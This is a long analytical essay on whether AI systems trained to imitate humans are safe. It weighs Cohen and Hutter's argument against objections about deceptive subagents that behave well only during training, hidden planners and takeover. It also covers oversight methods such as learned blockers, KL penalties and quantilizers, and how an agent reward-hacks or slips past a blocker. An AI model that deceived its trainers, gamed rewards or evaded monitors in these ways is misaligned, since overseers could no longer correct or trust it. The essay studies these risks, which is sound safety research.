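Their case rests on three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
2. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human.
3. A sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans is hard to tell from one.

Such a system would therefore very likely not take total control, by which Cohen and Hutter mean control that leaves everyone else defenceless. They also argue that training an imitator directs a great deal of optimisation at a safe target, being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who thinks the result will be catastrophic should have to justify every step in their account of how that would happen.

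The argument applies even to an imitator capable of taking over the world, because a system clever enough to overpower humanity should also be able to predict that a human wouldn't do so. The argument should therefore get stronger as the system becomes more capable, unlike many safety arguments, which get weaker.

However, a system may have one kind of cleverness without the other. Christiano, for one, expected real systems to be strong in some respects and weak in others. The third premise also depends on the situations in which one compares the imitator with a person. Training can make the two hard to tell apart in situations like those in the data, but the data contain no situation in which somebody could have taken over the world. The imitator has to predict correctly what a person would do in a case unlike any it has met. It probably would in crude cases, since it is easy to predict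 that a clerk who finds an unlocked armoury will not start a coup. Subtler cases are harder, because a takeover might consist of thousands of actions, such as sending emails, buying things and signing contracts, each of which a person could well have taken.

The second premise is true of a completed takeover, but a distinguisher is no longer useful by then. Training discourages a departure from human behaviour only to the extent that it worsens the score, and a rare departure barely does, as with the clerk's predictor. An advanced imitator may never depart from human behaviour in this way, but if it were likely to do so in only one situation in a million, we could hardly tell from its score.

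### Nobody has had the chance

After Vasco Grilo posted a link to Cohen and Hutter's draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, a reader objected to the first premise. The reader argued that nobody has been able to take over the world, so history is not evidence that people would decline to. The billions of people who have lived without ruling everybody would be evidence only if some of them could have taken control and chose not to, and there are no such cases. The reader thought that probably more than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, if they could get it and keep it.

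A defender of the argument replied that most people stop wanting more long before that point. Someone with ten million dollars has little reason to risk it for ten trillion. People also tend to acquire power gradually, so an imitator that grew powerful overnight would already be behaving unlike a human, and other imitators would probably oppose it. These points about human psychology are sensible, but they are extrapolations, so they give weaker support than the first premise seemed to offer when it looked like a historical fact.

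The objection is weaker against the claim that very few people would accept human extinction. Accepting extinction means accepting the death of one's own family and friends, and we can be fairly confident about how people feel about that without having seen an omnipotent person. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion needs only this part of the premise. It would still be true if a copy of some ambitious person seized power and ruled badly, because humanity would survive.

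Even a very small share of people who would welcome extinction may be too many for a system that imitates a whole population. Suppose one writer in ten million would welcome it, and a perfect imitator copies a new, randomly chosen writer in each conversation. Over a billion conversations, it would copy such a person about a hundred times. Each copy would have only that person's abilities, which is also why the world survives such people now. The reader on the forum thought imitators were probably safe because they would not be very powerful. That safety depends on limited abilities rather than good motives, so it ends when somebody makes the imitator more powerful.

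*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful copy of a human faster as technology improves, to get an effectively superhuman alignment researcher that people could justifiably trust. At a hundred times human speed, the copy would do a year's work in under four days. But nobody has seen how a person behaves at that speed, so trusting the copy would require extrapolating from how people behave at normal speed.

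### Optimally, or as a human would

In most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, some part of the imitator comes to control the whole system's behaviour for its own purposes. The machine learning researcher David Krueger made a different argument in 2019. "Do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", because people's habits, blind spots and fatigue affect how they plan and take a long time to describe. Learning systems tend to favour simple explanations, so an imitator might treat some of the actions in its data as those of an optimal planner and, in similar situations, do what an optimal planner would do. For most goals, the optimal plan involves first gaining control of everything that could interfere.

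Cohen and Hutter reply that people's actions don't look like that, even when people are at their most thorough. A researcher may spend hours agonising over the wording of a paper, but she doesn't act like a planner that would take over the world to make sure the paper is good. They think the argument seems plausible because it relies on two ideas of competence: ordinary diligence, which resembles the data, and world conquest, which the imitator is supposed to infer even though it doesn't resemble the data.

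They add that the imitator has to explain all its data at once. In a few contexts, every recorded action may happen to have been optimal, but "people act like people, except in contexts A, B and C, where they plan optimally" is still a more complicated explanation than "people act like people".

Evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. As an invented example, suppose that describing a human planner takes 100 bits more than describing an optimal one, so the learner starts out favouring the optimal planner by 2^100 to 1. Suppose also that the two accounts disagree about some of the person's choices, and that for each of these the human account gave her actual choice a probability of 50% and the optimal account gave it 0.1%. Each such choice shifts the odds towards the human account by a factor of 500, or about 9 bits. The human account is ahead after twelve of them, and a large training set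 would contain many more.

The calculation assumes a learner that weighs both accounts from the beginning. Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which may learn in jumps. A network might suddenly learn to plan in general, and only later refine this into the limited, rather lazy planning that people do. Krueger worried about the period in between. But during training, engineers only score the network's outputs and do not carry them out, so the danger would come from stopping training too early, or from situations so rare that the refinement never reached them. This worry is narrower than Krueger's original one, but the data contain the least information about those rare situations.

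### A planner inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, gave a shorter argument in 2023. He argued that if a system can simulate a person working out how to get what she wants, which is called means-end reasoning, then some part of the system must be able to do that kind of reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, this part will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then do so.

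They answer that a planning subroutine must be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. To predict a factory manager, for instance, the imitator might run the subroutine with the goal of manufacturing computers and with keystrokes as the available actions, some of which send emails or make payments. The subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers have been made at this point because nothing has sent the emails.

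Producing a plan would be the same as carrying it out in one case, where the available actions are writing values to the memory locations in which the planning subroutine puts its answer. But an imitator needs such a subroutine only to predict people, who do not act by writing to those locations, so there is no reason for it to run the subroutine on that problem. It also does not need the subroutine to plan better than humans do.

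The distinction between making a plan and carrying it out is sound, but an assistant is only useful if something carries out what it produces. If the system outputs the subroutine's keystrokes as its prediction and other software sends them, the plan is carried out. Its safety still depends on whether the human would have made the same plan. Yudkowsky also seems right that the predictor has the ability to plan, and later training, such as training it to earn a reward, could put that ability to another use.

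### A subagent that waits

Cohen and Hutter spend longest on *deceptive alignment*, an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to an imitator, the argument goes like this:

1. Training produces a network that contains a subagent, a part with its own goal that controls the network's output.
2. The subagent believes that it is inside a program in training, and that training will alter it if the network predicts badly.
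3. It therefore makes the network imitate people well, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. After training, it uses the network's output to pursue that goal.

This network would score as well as an honest one during training, so the engineers could not tell from the score which one they had.

Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and that their examples involved reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also dispute the second step, arguing that a subagent would exist in an imitator only because it helped the network predict people. It wouldn't need to represent itself as part of a world that continues after the current computation. A subagent that represented the computation as its whole world would predict people equally well and be simpler.

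Their objection to the third step is that training would gradually remove the subagent. Even a deceptive network must contain some part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent only ever approves that part's answer, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or reuse its weights to spot exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it can only choose whether to approve the answer, and that choice gives it no control over how training changes thousands of separate weights.

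Cohen and Hutter expect a similar result if the same weights are used for both tasks. Suppose a network learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists on recordings, and the engineers then stop giving it recordings. It gradually loses the ability to name artists as its weights adapt to pictures. They think the ability to scheme would fade in the same way.

They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It may also overstate how strongly training would act against a dormant part of the network. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, and a dormant part has little effect, so it might fade slowly or survive until training put its weights to better use. As for the second step, a language model's training text describes neural networks, training and deployment at length, so the model will certainly acquire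 these ideas, even if it has no need to apply them to itself. These points don't make a deceptive imitator likely, but they make it harder to be sure that training would remove one.

The remaining three arguments are more exotic. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might take over the world to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have seen its choices affect only a computation. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting its data and that these beings would slip in well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter think this explanation of the data is needlessly complicated. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a text imitator might continue its own output as the story of an AI that takes over the world. They answer that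 the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world.

### Copying people's faults

Cohen and Hutter set out to rule out extinction, but an imitator can still do plenty of lesser harm. People lie, steal and make mistakes, so faithful copies will too. If the invoice clerk would accept one bribe in her career, ten thousand exact copies of her, working at other firms for as long as she did, would accept about ten thousand bribes. The copies would also share her weaknesses, so a fraudster who found a story that worked on one could use it on all the others.

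People disagree about how bad humans are. Steven Byrnes (2026) takes a fairly kind view of them in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). In the comments, he asks readers to imagine an elderly woman snowed in with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever find out what she does. He predicts that over 90% of people in her place would try to comfort the daughter, and that few would do the dishes instead or torture her out of curiosity. The reader he was answering agreed that people care about one another, but thought this was weak compared with their other incentives, since people throughout history have done very cruel things because it was convenient or fun. Another commenter thought that even people who are not sociopaths are often ruthless once they hold a lot of power.

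Even if people behave well mainly because of the consequences, a predictor that faces none can still behave well, because it copies the caution of people who could lose their jobs or go to prison. But when its input makes clear that nobody is watching, the accurate prediction is whatever people do when they are unobserved, which may be worse.

### Why a safe imitator might not help

Byrnes agrees that imitation makes language models mild, but he doesn't think this will keep people safe. He asks how an AI system could do something very difficult, such as founding an innovative company and running it for years. Acting at random would never achieve this, so something must explain how the system finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

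One is *consequentialism*, by which Byrnes means that the system in effect has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work like this, and he expects them to be ruthless by default. If the objective is for a person to be happy, the system will maximise the probability that she is, which might mean drugging her by force. An objective that penalises lying in effect penalises getting caught.

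The other explanation is imitation. An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because the people it copies aren't. Byrnes claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitation, in pretraining. He thinks this also limits them, because a system that copies people cannot go far beyond what people have already worked out. He predicts that either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will eventually become superintelligent, or somebody will make language models superintelligent by making them consequentialist. In both cases he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it. On this view, Cohen and Hutter's work could be entirely correct and still make little difference to the outcome.

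Several commenters asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes added a third, conventional programming, but didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He said that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is weak, because approaches can also be combined. One commenter suggested letting a capable model think for a long time and then training it on the best of its own conclusions.

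Another commenter observed that people are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation, yet are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks evolution gave people social instincts, and he is working on how to give AI systems something similar, but nobody yet knows how. Some readers wondered whether imitation might work instead. A system that copied how people pursue their goals might also copy their restraint, and then discover new things as people do. For that to happen, imitation would have to capture how people learn as well as what they know.

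### Knowledge without the learning

Byrnes took up this question in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. *Continual learning* means acquiring knowledge and skills indefinitely, as people do. Byrnes argues that it involves building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones, as well as keeping track of new information. A 35-year-old expert has had twenty more years to do this than a 15-year-old, so no set of notes would let the 15-year-old do the expert's work.

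His main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. It starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained on this whole process to predict the program's next move. The engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Will it keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it uses strategies that weren't in its training data?

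Byrnes says no. The original program improved because its weights changed. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes within the temporary calculations it uses to choose a move. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by searching every possible algorithm for the one it was observing. Training can only give a real transformer the fixed calculation that fits best. In practice, finding out what a learning algorithm will do after millions of steps means running that algorithm, which is no longer training by imitation.

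He thinks the same is true of copying people. Suppose a thousand people spend a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and keep diaries. A language model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and all the usual beginners' misconceptions. It would not learn how to make sense of new subjects, so it could not invent a new field.

Byrnes proposes an experiment that nobody has carried out. Engineers would remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its *context window*, the text it can take into account, and ask it tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. He predicts the model would fail. He also imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of a century. He expects they would emerge with new sciences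 and schools of philosophy, and he doesn't believe a group of language models with very long context windows would do the same. He thinks future models might match the humans if the data centre were sealed for only a minute, because humans can't learn much in a minute either.

### Where the limit might lie

Some readers thought Byrnes had identified a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can carry out only a limited sequence of learning steps, regardless of its context length or training. A network with a large memory that it updates as it runs could in principle do more. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that anyone could train such a network to do this in practice. One commenter reported training a small network of this general type to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing between slot machines.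 The training covered 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This suggests that imitation can capture at least a simple learning rule, although learning which machine pays best requires little more than keeping a few averages and is far simpler than inventing linear algebra.

Others pointed out that language models can write notes to themselves. The number of layers limits how much sequential calculation a model can do in one pass, but the model can make another pass for each token it writes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layers of calculation in sequence. Byrnes replied that the notes are only more text for the model to read. The weights have not changed, so each new pass has to make sense of the notes from scratch. The last layer's results get back to the first layer only through the chosen token, which carries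 at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. His opponent agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers.

One reader cited experiments in which a model trained on records of another program's learning appeared to have learned how to learn. Byrnes suspected that such models had learned only the solution. A man who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game, and then beats it himself in five minutes, has not learned how to learn. Byrnes suggested ending the records before the first program had finished improving, then checking whether the model kept improving on its own. The reader thought a graph in one of the papers already showed such improvement, but later agreed that he had misread it.

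Engineers could also let the weights change. Readers mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a method released by Sakana AI in February 2026, in which a second network turns new material into a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes did not think this amounted to real continual learning. If some method of this kind did succeed, he would attribute the learning to the program that updates the weights, not to imitation. He also thinks that a model trained on its own conclusions will become more confident in its mistakes unless something outside it separates good ideas from bad. Whatever does this becomes a training objective, and he expects enough training on it to remove the mildness that came from pretraining.

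A more hopeful commenter proposed continuing to train the model's character throughout. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and a model might do the same. He thought a good character was more likely than not to survive. Neither he nor Byrnes had experimental evidence.

Researchers may not wait for this disagreement to be settled. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context, the approach Byrnes considers inadequate. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make this approach quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes could still be right, since a model can be useful without being able to found a new science. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made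 a stronger prediction, reported in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods which change the weights may be closer than people think, and warns that some alignment research assumes the weights stay frozen.

Byrnes's claim bears on Cohen and Hutter's third premise. If Byrnes is right, today's imitators are easy to tell from humans over a long enough period, because a person who works at something for ten years changes far more than an imitator does. This difference is harmless, since the imitator merely falls short of the human. But a system that keeps learning in use, towards any target other than human behaviour, might come to differ from humans in harmful ways, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply to it.

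Yudkowsky doubts that imitation has a ceiling at the human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post, he argued that predicting what people write is harder than writing it. A person can report an experiment's result by looking at it, but a model predicting the report has to work out the result. Similarly, a person can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model predicting that text has to factor the product. Training would therefore keep rewarding greater intelligence long after the model surpassed the people it predicts. Byrnes calls this view even more pessimistic than his own and rejects it. The argument shows that perfect prediction requires more than human ability, but not that training will achieve it. A superhuman predictor that acted on its predictions would still write like a person, and its extra ability would stay hidden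 unless further training put it to another use.

### What results in mathematics can settle

Mathematics seems a good place to look for a limit on what language models can do, because mathematicians can check whether a result is correct and often whether it is new. In March 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, had not come up with useful new concepts. He was reporting opinion at the time, and one such concept from a model would be enough to overturn it. A difficult proof that relied on existing concepts would not be, because he accepts that models can combine what they know in new ways.

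This makes the claim hard to test against finished results. When a commenter pointed out that models can already do programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, Byrnes replied that a person who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do them without learning anything new. One could say something similar about most proofs, and it is rarely clear how much of a result was already in the training data. The linear algebra experiment would be a better test, but someone would have to train a large model specially for it.

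It is also unclear how much of the achievement is due to imitation. One reader cited a new system in which a language model wrote proofs and Lean, a proof-checking program, checked them, and thought this resembled how human mathematics advances. Byrnes objected that people did mathematics for centuries without proof checkers. In any case, training a model to satisfy a checker is not imitation, so its success doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim that imitation has a ceiling. It does count against his other claim, that language models owe almost all their abilities to pretraining.

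To support that second claim, Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Commenters replied that developers have since come to rely on it more. Byrnes distinguishes between the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the abilities it adds. Suppose the pretrained model finds a certain proof once in every 1,000 attempts. It has a 95% chance of finding the proof in 3,000 attempts, so if reinforcement learning makes it succeed every time, the model has become more reliable but has not learned to find a proof it could not find before. If the chance had been one in 10^100, no feasible amount of sampling would have found the proof. Byrnes says that if reinforcement learning often produced results like that and the models stayed mild, he might be confused, though he would not necessarily change his mind.

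Even Olmo's training process, which is fully published, does not give a clear answer. The smaller Olmo model had nearly reached its final score in competition mathematics before reinforcement learning began. But it had learned from the reasoning of other language models, and reinforcement learning may already have shaped those models.

Cohen and Hutter's safety argument does not cover systems trained with even a small amount of reinforcement learning. They and their colleagues describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents held close to a purely predictive base policy. The argument therefore covers the base policy but not the agent. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and treat imitators more leniently. A regulator who followed this advice would have to decide how to treat a language model that begins as an imitator and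 is then trained to pursue a reward.

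## Penalising departures from human behaviour

When engineers train a predictor further to earn a reward, they can penalise it for departing from human behaviour. "Penalising deviation" can refer to two quite different methods. In one, a person watches what the agent does and marks particular acts as wrong, and the agent receives a penalty in training for each mark. In the other, a formula sets the penalty according to how much the agent's probabilities differ from those of a base policy, and nobody judges whether any particular act was bad.

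The formula would penalise the invoice software for using a harmless greeting that the clerk never uses, but not for copying her habit of paying a friend's invoices early, which her manager would object to.

### A person who can block the agent

An agent that learns from reward alone has to try an act, or something like it, before it can learn that the act is bad. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting a person between the agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action. If the person considers it catastrophic, she sends a safe action in its place, and the agent receives a large negative reward. The computer records every proposal and whether she blocked it. After about four and a half hours, a neural network learns from these records to imitate her decisions, and this *blocker* oversees the agent from then on. The blocker predicts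 the person's interventions rather than what she would do herself.

They tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

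For comparison, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking some agents' catastrophic actions after the first few hours but kept penalising them. These agents went on causing catastrophes, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game. In Pong, this was probably because the agent forgot what it had learned. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen is no longer penalised for going there, and it forgets to avoid it as it learns other things. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. When they stopped the agent from learning, its attempts at forbidden moves fell from about 12 per thousand games to 3, and to none when it also always took its most likely action. Unlike a block, a penalty therefore protects people only while the agent remembers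 it.

However, blocking fails when the blocker doesn't recognise an action it should stop. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, and an agent can score more there than on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it there. The blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. The agent found the method by trying actions at random and repeating what scored well, without any knowledge of the blocker. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths.

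They also worked out how much human time the scheme needs:

human time = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about four and a half hours. It took so little time only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. With an agent that attempted one in every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall off, the paper's estimate was at least a year. The invoice firm would have the same problem, because payments that should be blocked are rare.

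### Marks on recorded behaviour

A person can also mark recordings, which avoids mistakes during training. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal by a particular route, past hazards it could not see. It learned from 10 to 50 good demonstrations and from 50 flawed ones, in which the robot wandered and never reached the goal. A person replayed the flawed recordings and pressed one key when the robot kept to the route or headed towards it, and another when it strayed. Each press applied to the preceding 600 milliseconds.

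The learner imitates all the recordings, good and flawed, but its loss has an extra term. At the usual setting, the term for an act with one mark against it is the learner's current probability of that act multiplied by ln 10. This pushes the learner towards a version of its own policy in which the act has a tenth of its former weight. If the learner would choose an act half the time and the person marks it as wrong, the target probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. A mark of approval instead divides the weight of every other act by ten.

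With only 10 good demonstrations, the best imitation method gave the following results. The last two rows show the results of other methods, which used the person's marks as a reward or to rank pairs of recordings.

| Method | Middle route: reached goal | Middle route: steps in hazards | Edge route: reached goal | Edge route: steps in hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 86% | 15% | 59% | 24% |
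| Imitation with penalties from marks | 95% | 2% | 71% | 10% |
| Marks as reward | 52% | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Marks used to rank pairs | 57% | 30% | 57% | 27% |

Poole and Lee's headline figure, a reduction in bad steps of up to 98%, comes from a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, where a program supplied the marks. With human marks, the largest reductions were 92% on the middle route and 67% on the edge route. Nearly all of the improvement came from disapproval, since leaving out the approvals made almost no difference on either route. Marking only half the flawed recordings reduced performance slightly, and marking a fifth of them was barely better than marking none.

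The edge route was harder because few of the flawed recordings went near it, so most of the marks were about irrelevant behaviour. More generally, a person can mark only what she sees. If the invoice software starts using a new way to raise its score after the marking is over, no mark will penalise it. A statistical distance from a base policy doesn't have this gap, because it applies to every act, including those nobody has thought of.

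### Charging for improbable behaviour

The usual version gives the agent the objective

expected reward − β · KL(agent‖base)

where β sets the price of each nat of divergence. Designers of game-playing agents also use it, to keep the agents close to human play. The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each action x with probability

base(x) · e^(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(x) · e^(reward(x)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this solution into the objective, which becomes

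β · ln Z − β · KL(agent‖solution)

The agent can't affect the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the agent's policy equals the solution. So the optimal policy is the base policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose an invoice arrives with a small discrepancy, and the software earns a point for each invoice it clears. A predictor of the clerk's actions holds the invoice with probability 0.90, which earns nothing, and clears it with probability 0.0999, which earns one point. With probability 0.0001 it splits the invoice into ten smaller ones and clears them all, which earns ten points but helps nobody.

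| β | Holds | Clears | Splits | KL from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.07% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 76.7% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 9.2 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 takes the software from cheating occasionally to cheating most of the time. Ten points multiply an action's weight by e^5, or about 148, at β = 2 and by e^10, or about 22,000, at β = 1. The probability of the useful action never gets much above 17%, because once the penalty is weak enough for it to grow, the probability of the exploit grows faster.

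The right β also depends on how large the reward can get, which the engineers may not know. If splitting the invoice into twenty pieces earned 20 points, the software would do it 67% of the time at β = 2, a setting that had looked fairly safe. Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they fine-tuned a language model. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it followed that strategy despite the fixed penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead gave it a *KL budget*, a limit on total divergence that applied however much reward was available.

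### What a budget guarantees

Suppose for now that the base policy is the trusted human herself, not a predictor of her. (The engineers will have only a predictor, which weakens everything that follows.) If some outcome has probability p under the human, then an agent within its budget can raise it to at most the probability x for which

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) = budget

The left-hand side is the divergence between two policies when we record only whether the outcome happened. Ignoring the other details can't increase the divergence, so the full divergence is at least this large. The table gives the highest probability that each budget allows.

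| How often the human lets it happen | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the attractive part of the guarantee, because an agent with any finite budget won't do anything the human would never do, regardless of the reward. But the guarantee is surprisingly weak for outcomes that are merely very rare under the human. A budget of 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome certain, because the number of nats required depends on the logarithm of the probability. To keep such an outcome below one in a thousand, the engineers would have to set the budget at about 0.006 nats. In the invoice example, the policy at β = 5 already uses half of that, yet it clears only 12% of the invoices, compared with the clerk's 10%.

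These are worst cases, because an agent uses its budget on a rare outcome only if the reward favours that outcome, and many rare outcomes bring no reward. But the budget covers the whole task, so an agent can use up a large budget over a long task without looking unusual at any point. For example, a language model that departs from the base policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token uses 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

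Replacing KL divergence with another measure, such as total variation distance, may make things worse. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent with a limit on this distance makes an action more likely than it was under the base policy only if that action is optimal for its reward. When people want a penalty, the optimal action is the one they are worried about. With a limit of 10%, for example, the invoice software would split invoices 10% of the time even if the clerk never did.

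### Choosing at random from the best

In the budget calculation, an agent could use its entire allowance on one action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, that prevents this. Her *quantilizer* sorts actions by expected reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's probability, and chooses at random within it. Each action it keeps gets its base probability divided by q, except that an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. All other actions get zero. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

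Suppose that actions also have a cost that the reward leaves out. The cost may be anything, provided that it is never negative. Since no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base policy) / q

On average, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions can therefore do at most ten times as much hidden harm as the base policy, and one that chooses from the top 1% can do at most a hundred times as much.

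In the invoice example with q = 0.01, the quantilizer splits the invoice 1% of the time and clears it normally the other 99%. The KL-penalised software with β = 2 splits it about as often, 1.4% of the time, but clears it normally only 15% of the time. The quantilizer is more useful here because its behaviour depends only on the order of the rewards, so it would still split invoices 1% of the time even if doing so earned a million points.

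A quantilizer is much better at keeping rare outcomes rare than a limit on KL divergence alone. With q = 0.01, its KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 10,000. An agent limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could raise it to 38%.

A simple way to get nearly the same effect is to draw 100 actions from the base policy and take the one with the highest reward. The exploit can be chosen only if it is among those 100, and the chance of that is just under 1%.

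Taylor also proved that if the engineers know only the hidden cost's average under the base policy, limiting how much any action's probability can grow gives the best available guarantee, and for a given limit the quantilizer earns the most reward. One contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since RLHF also keeps a policy near a safe one. The theorem explains why limiting the growth in probabilities is the right way to do this when a safe policy is easy to specify and the cost is not.

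### When a quantilizer helps

*When to use quantilization* examines what happens without the same assumption. If there is a limit to how bad any action's hidden effects can be, an agent may do best by maximising. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, we learn very little from the base policy's average, because the clerk's rare disasters and rare triumphs may cancel out. A quantilizer that happened to select for the disasters could do unlimited harm, and only exact imitation has a guarantee. The post considers this second case more realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions may have consequences far into the future.

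Even when hidden effects can only be bad, quantilizing may not beat imitation. Suppose the clerk's conduct does 0.02 points of hidden harm per invoice. Imitating her earns about 0.10 points, so it is worth at least 0.08 after that harm. With q = 0.1, the software earns 1.01 points and does at most 0.20 points of harm, which guarantees 0.81. With q = 0.01, it earns only slightly more, 1.09 points, but may do 2 points of harm, so the guarantee falls to −0.91. If the clerk's conduct did ten times as much harm, imitation would have the best guarantee of the three. The post concludes that quantilizing helps when some actions that people take fairly often do much better than the average human action.

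The random choice is essential. The post also describes agents that score each action by its reward minus a penalty for being improbable under the base policy, then take the highest-scoring action. These agents resemble KL-penalised agents, but they take the same action every time. In the invoice example, such an agent would always hold the invoice at a penalty weight of 2 and always split it at a weight of 1. If the chosen action does hidden harm, the agent causes that harm in full at every opportunity.

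MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is told to reduce cancer deaths and might do so by causing more deaths from some other disease. If the base policy is very unlikely to do this, the quantilizer will probably not do it either, however well it scores. The same applies to building a second AI system and telling it to maximise the reward, which would be an easy way for an agent to meet a modest target. This protection depends on the base policy, and the quantilizer does badly if that policy's ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

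Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. Suppose the software handles ten invoices in a row with q = 0.1. If each payment does its harm separately, the total is still at most ten times the clerk's. But if the harm comes from one particular series of ten payments that together empty the account, the software can make that series 10^10 times as likely, because it can make each payment ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward at each step. This covers harm from separate payments, but not harm that appears only in the combination.

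### From the KL penalty to the quantilizer

The KL penalty and the quantilizer both belong to a larger family, which Taylor described in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. The Rényi divergence of order α between the agent's policy P and the base policy Q is

D(P‖Q) = ln( Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

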